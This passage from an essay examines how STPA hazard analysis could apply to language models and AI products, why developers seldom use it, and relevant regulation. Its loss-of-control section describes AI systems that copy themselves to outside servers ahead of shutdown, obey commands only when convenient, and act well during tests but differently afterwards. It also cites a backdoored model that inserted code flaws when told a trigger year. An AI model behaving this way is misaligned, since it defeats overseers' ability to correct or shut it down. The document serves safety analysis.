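The developer could still analyse its own operations. It controls who can access the weights, which tests must finish before a release, and who can withdraw a model afterwards. Koessler and Schuett's sketch of a company training a dangerous model took roughly this approach. The lack of a defined use seriously hinders an STPA of everything a model might do, but it hinders an STPA of the developer much less.

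Neither kind of analysis settles whether the system should exist. In their interview study, Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that classifies people by gender. STPA might make such software marginally safer, but it would not address the objection to automating the task at all.

### Roles that change

In the second step, the analyst has to decide what controls what. A language model that drafts an email for someone to check is a controlled process, but it becomes a controller if the user lets it send emails without checking. Because the same weights can have both roles on the same day, Rismani and colleagues tell analysts to draw a separate control structure for each arrangement.

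In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) suggest preparing a set of standard diagrams. In one, people control an AI directly. In others, an automated controller containing an AI stands between the people and the process, or the people use an AI to help them decide. An analyst would choose the diagram closest to the system being studied and use its ready-made list of causes to prompt ideas. Barrett and colleagues have completed the list for only one simple arrangement, in which people control a process that contains an AI. They have not yet covered groups of AI agents, systems that modify their own training, or systems in which nobody is clearly in charge.

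In the 2022 interviews, a research scientist said it was very hard to get people who work on machine learning to write down a model of the whole system. This could explain why teams avoid STPA, although teams that cannot describe how their own product fits together would probably benefit most from trying it.

Analysts usually draw the model as a single box in the control diagram, as in the openpilot and text-to-image studies. Supporters can fairly answer that a human driver is also drawn as a single box, and that nobody expects the analyst to model the driver's neurons.

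### Open-ended outputs

A chatbot might have only one control action, "answers the user". As with an emergency brake, the analyst has four boxes to fill in, one for each way the action can be unsafe. But "gives a harmful answer" covers everything from a wrong dose of medicine to a working cyberattack. A useful entry has to specify the context that makes the answer harmful, and there are too many contexts to list.

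Rismani and colleagues report that identifying unsafe control actions needed little modification for AI. They found that whether an action was unsafe often depended more on its social setting than on technical timing. They sorted unsafe actions into malfunctions, poor design decisions or misuse, and failures of coordination between people. But their text-to-image analysis left out the model's own control actions, so it did not really test whether an analyst can list them.

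An agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools, may be easier to analyse than a chatbot. Suppose an agent can read a calendar, send an email and make a payment. These three control actions give a table with 12 boxes, and one entry might be that the agent makes a payment the account holder has not approved. The advantage disappears if one of the tools runs any code the agent writes, because that single action could do almost anything a computer can. The resulting requirement might be to replace the general tool with several narrow ones, though the agent could then do somewhat less for its user.

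### Causes inside the network

A developer who finds that a pedestrian detector fails at night can count the night-time images in its training set. Tracing a failure to its cause is much harder for a model trained on a large part of the internet. If a chatbot agrees with a user's delusion, the cause might be in the internet text, in later training that rewarded pleasing answers, or in the instructions the company wrote for the product. An analyst can list all three, but would need experiments to choose between them.

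PHASE offers a way to narrow the search for a failure's cause. Rismani and colleagues give three possible causes of a misdiagnosis involving their sepsis warning system: the training data lacked a condition found in that hospital, the model learned badly, or the doctor misunderstood the alarm. The first and third suggest what to change and who should change it, but the second gives an engineer very little to work on. Adding the developers to the control structure gives the analyst more decisions to examine, but it does not reveal what the network has learned.

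Barrett and colleagues defend STPA by comparing models with people, who are also "grown" and somewhat inscrutable, yet whom analysts have included in control structures for years. The comparison is fair up to a point. An analyst who writes that an operator ignored an alarm because of tiredness can rely on people's shared experience of being tired. Analysts have less experience of this kind to draw on for a language model, and what developers learn about one model may not apply to the next.

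### A model with aims of its own

In many STPA scenarios, a controller causes harm because its process model is wrong, as with the emergency brake and the broken-down car. But a capable AI model pursuing an aim its developers did not intend might have an accurate picture of its situation. It could copy itself elsewhere because it has correctly identified that an operator is about to shut it down, and better information would make it more dangerous.

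Barrett and colleagues deal with this by placing the mistake in the human controller. In their main example, an AI's goals differ from the ones its designers intended and its operator assumes, and the AI obeys commands only when they don't interfere with its actual goals. Because the operator's process model is wrong, the operator does not give a command such as the kill switch, or applies it for the wrong length of time. The entry also lists the AI features behind this scenario, including "situational awareness", a model's knowledge of its own circumstances.

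The reply works well enough to produce ordinary STPA entries. The table shows how an analyst might fill in the four types for the command "shut down the model".

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | The operator does not shut down the model while it is copying itself to an outside server |
| Given | The operator shuts down the model while a hospital depends on it and has no backup |
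| Given too early, too late or out of order | The operator shuts down the model after it has finished copying itself |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The operator restarts the model before anyone has found out how it reached the outside server |

Writing these entries doesn't require understanding the model's weights. Barrett and colleagues expect timing and duration to be particularly difficult because an AI may act much faster than the people controlling it. If an agent takes ten actions a second and its operator needs 30 seconds to notice a problem and respond, the agent completes 300 actions in that time. The team might therefore require approval before certain actions, since an operator who only watches would respond too late to prevent them.

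Feedback is a harder problem, because a model with situational awareness might behave well during a test and differently afterwards. The operator's picture of the model could then become less accurate with every test it passes. A physical hazard such as an icy road does not change because engineers are testing it. STPA accounts for false feedback, but the usual remedy, a better sensor or more tests, assumes that the process is not adjusting its behaviour to the measurement.

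STPA's supporters can point out that deliberate harm has always been within the method's scope. Leveson's definition of an accident in *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems* includes intentional losses, such as those from security breaches. Barrett and colleagues add that a chief executive already controls thousands of people who are collectively far more capable than the executive, and some of them may be dishonest. An organisation can respond with audits and divided authority, which are also reasonable safeguards for a model.

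Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that AI deception may differ from human deception in speed and scale. They do not try to solve alignment, and they leave open whether their framework could apply to systems much more intelligent than people. They suggest that if no effective control structure is possible for such a system, trying to draw one could help its designers understand that they should not build it. This would be a valuable result, but it depends on the analysts noticing that their controls would not work, and they can draw an arrow labelled "shut down" whether or not the model would obey.

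### Time, skills and incentives

Difficulties with the method only partly explain why it was seldom applied to frontier models, because a company that wanted an STPA could have analysed its own release decisions without solving any of those difficulties. The table compares other explanations and the evidence for each.

| Explanation | Evidence | What is conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| The analysis is too slow for release schedules | People in both interview studies described this conflict, and one company found another new method too complicated for its schedule | That a frontier developer tried STPA and gave up for this reason |
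| Too few people know the method | One client struggled with training, and interviewees found STPA unfamiliar | How many trained analysts frontier developers had |
| No regulator required it | Formal hazard analysis was most common in regulated industries | That a legal requirement would have produced useful analyses |
| Companies relied on capability thresholds and model evaluations | Their published safety frameworks use both | That they considered STPA and preferred these |
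| Looking for hazards could create liability | Interviewees told Martelaro and colleagues that this discouraged some organisations | That it influenced frontier developers |

The conflict with release schedules is the best-supported explanation. One person who spoke to Martelaro and colleagues complained that the work is never finished, because the team has to start again as soon as it has reviewed the existing system. Interviews by Rismani and colleagues help explain why companies did not allow more time. Product teams were rewarded for launches, and an AI ethics analyst said that assessing risks brings in no revenue and can delay a product. Some companies let teams choose whether to have an ethical review.

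A company that releases a new model every few months might replace a model before finishing its analysis, if the analysis took as long as Google's five-month pilot on service reliability. But much of the control structure would stay the same, since the same people would probably still approve releases and receive test results. The team could update the analysis, which should take less time than starting again.

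Leveson (2024), in *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, describes the systems approach as "orders of magnitude less expensive". That may persuade an aircraft manufacturer that already pays for large safety analyses, but for an AI company that does no formal hazard analysis, STPA would be an added expense. STPA was also the slowest of the three methods in Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's experiment.

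A lack of trained people is a plausible explanation, but there is less evidence for it. As late as April 2026, the Software Engineering Institute (2026), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, advertised a webcast that would introduce STPA and explain how to apply it to AI systems. An introductory webcast is weak evidence of how many people already know the method. A shortage could also be as much a result of low demand as a cause of it.

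Regulation probably matters, though it can't be the whole explanation. Martelaro and colleagues cite earlier research that found professional safety work follows legal requirements more than new theory. Google's pilot shows that a technology company may try STPA without being required to. However, an unreliable service costs its owner money directly, while other people bear much of the harm from an unsafe model.

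Capability thresholds avoid a problem with the first step of STPA, which is difficult to carry out when a model's use is undefined. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, at which a company says it will add safeguards. Tests called model evaluations help show whether a model has reached that level, and a company can run them without knowing who will use the model or for what. This is a good reason to choose capability thresholds, but there is no direct evidence that any company compared them with STPA.

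The two approaches are also used to answer different questions, so a company could use both. An evaluation may show that a model can help with a cyberattack. In an STPA, analysts would ask who receives that result, whether that person can stop the release, and what happens if the result arrives a day after the launch.

### Products built on language models

From 2024 onwards, several teams analysed products built on language models. This is some evidence that the opacity of neural networks was not the main obstacle, since opacity should have made these products as hard to analyse as the models themselves.

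*Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024) analyzes a system that answers questions about military planning orders, which can each exceed 100 pages. An embedding model turns text into lists of numbers so that the software can find passages with similar meanings. A retrieval program fetches the relevant passages, and a language model uses them to write an answer. In the paper's main example, the loss is a planning decision based on faulty information, and the hazard is a wrong answer from the system.

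The analysis produced 17 unsafe control actions: three for the embedding model, four for the retrieval program, four for the language model, and six for the human user, the remote interface and the system as a whole. The four for the language model are giving a false answer, answering too late, not answering, and revealing information it should not share. Four are enough because the system has only one task, but the same model used as a general chatbot would need a far longer list.

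Schulker then compared the 17 actions with the kinds of measurement that researchers use for language models. Some of the measurements were irrelevant to the losses, and nothing in the research literature helped to measure the risks to cybersecurity and information security. A team could use this comparison to drop irrelevant tests and look for missing ones.

The entries are brief by the Handbook's standards. "LLM provides response too late" omits what the planner is doing at the time and how late is dangerous. The presentation opens with an experiment on a deceptive model, which wrote secure code when told that the year was 2023 and inserted weaknesses when told it was 2024, but none of the 17 entries describes deliberate deception. The entry for a false answer covers the result of deception, but the team would still need a loss scenario for a deceptive model that gives correct answers throughout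 testing.

In *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, Charnetzki and Pomales (2025) built on Schulker's work for the US Department of Defense. They also studied a language model that retrieves documents, this time in a fictional case of intelligence analysis. The table lists their six general hazard scenarios with the ratings they gave for that case.

| Hazard scenario | Technical risk | Severity for the mission | Includes a test of the model alone |
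|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious user obtains malicious content | High | Moderate | Yes |
| A user puts the system to an unauthorised use | Low | Moderate | No |
| A harmless prompt produces unacceptable content | Low | Low | Yes |
| Nobody notices a poor answer | High | High | Yes |
| The user cannot correct a poor answer | Low | High | No |
| The user relies on the system too much or too little | Moderate | Moderate | No |

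The last column gives the best reason here to look beyond model evaluations. For three of the six scenarios, Charnetzki and Pomales propose no test of the model alone. Even the scenario they rated highest requires a test with users, because a benchmark can measure how often the model gives a poor answer but not whether anyone notices.

Their presentation is weaker evidence for STPA itself. It follows a question from the user to the system and then to a decision, but includes no control structure or list of unsafe control actions. The scenarios draw on existing catalogues of AI risks, so the team might have reached similar ones with another method. The team also rated technical risk by how common a hazard is likely to be, although the Handbook advises against debating likelihood.

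Charnetzki and Pomales found that producing a reasonably complete set of hazards from a "blank page" was very difficult and slow, even for experts in AI and in the task. The long lists then overwhelmed the people who had to set priorities. Their account is better evidence of the effort required than the 2022 interviews, because their team had done the work. Their solution was a set of scenarios that each new project can adapt.

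Others hoped that language models would reduce the work. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), a position paper, observes that people who build products with machine learning seldom look for hazards in advance, and proposes using language models to support methods such as STPA. Its example produced 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, and merging reduced the hazards to 50. Reading the original hazards at one minute each would take more than 19 hours. Even 50 is far more than the two to six hazards that the PHASE guideline recommends as a start. The proposal may give analysts a starting point, but it could also leave them with longer lists to review. In separate tests by Kaya and colleagues, two chatbots did poorly at STPA on their own, which is another reason to keep people involved.

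Other teams have applied STPA where the task is clear. *Ensuring Safety in AI/LLM Systems for Open-Source Intelligence*, by Davison, Walsh and Lau, applies it to systems that help analysts work with publicly available information. Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025) used it to study language models in safety-critical systems and proposed better validation and training for the engineers who rely on them. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, by Negri of Amazon Robotics (2026), proposes an architecture derived from STPA in which a separate supervisor checks a robot while it operates, although the framework was still in development.

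The language models in these products are as hard to inspect as the ones in general chatbots, so opacity alone did not stop people from using STPA. A defined task seems to have made STPA much easier to use. But several of the teams worked on defence or safety-critical systems, where formal safety analysis is already normal, and that could explain their success as much as the narrower task does.

### What companies and governments ask for

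*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, which applied the method to a frontier AI deployment in 2025, noted that frontier companies did not describe in detail any structured approach to identifying hazards.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to follow a structured process for identifying systemic risks (large-scale risks from the most capable models) and to develop scenarios for each risk they identify. They must always consider four risks, including loss of control. The code does not require STPA, so a company could write its scenarios without drawing a control structure.

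The code nevertheless defines loss of control in terms close to STPA's. In the definition, which Barrett and colleagues quote, people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. An analyst could treat these as three control actions and test each against the four types of unsafe control action, as in the shutdown table above. A company that did so would have a systematic basis for its scenarios and could show a regulator which cases it had considered.

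The United States had no equivalent federal law in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, described three major proposals before Congress that month. All three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Evaluations alone would give developers a stronger reason to measure what a model can do than to examine how their own decisions could go wrong. One proposal, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they would be well placed to find out who sees a worrying test result and whether that person can delay a release.
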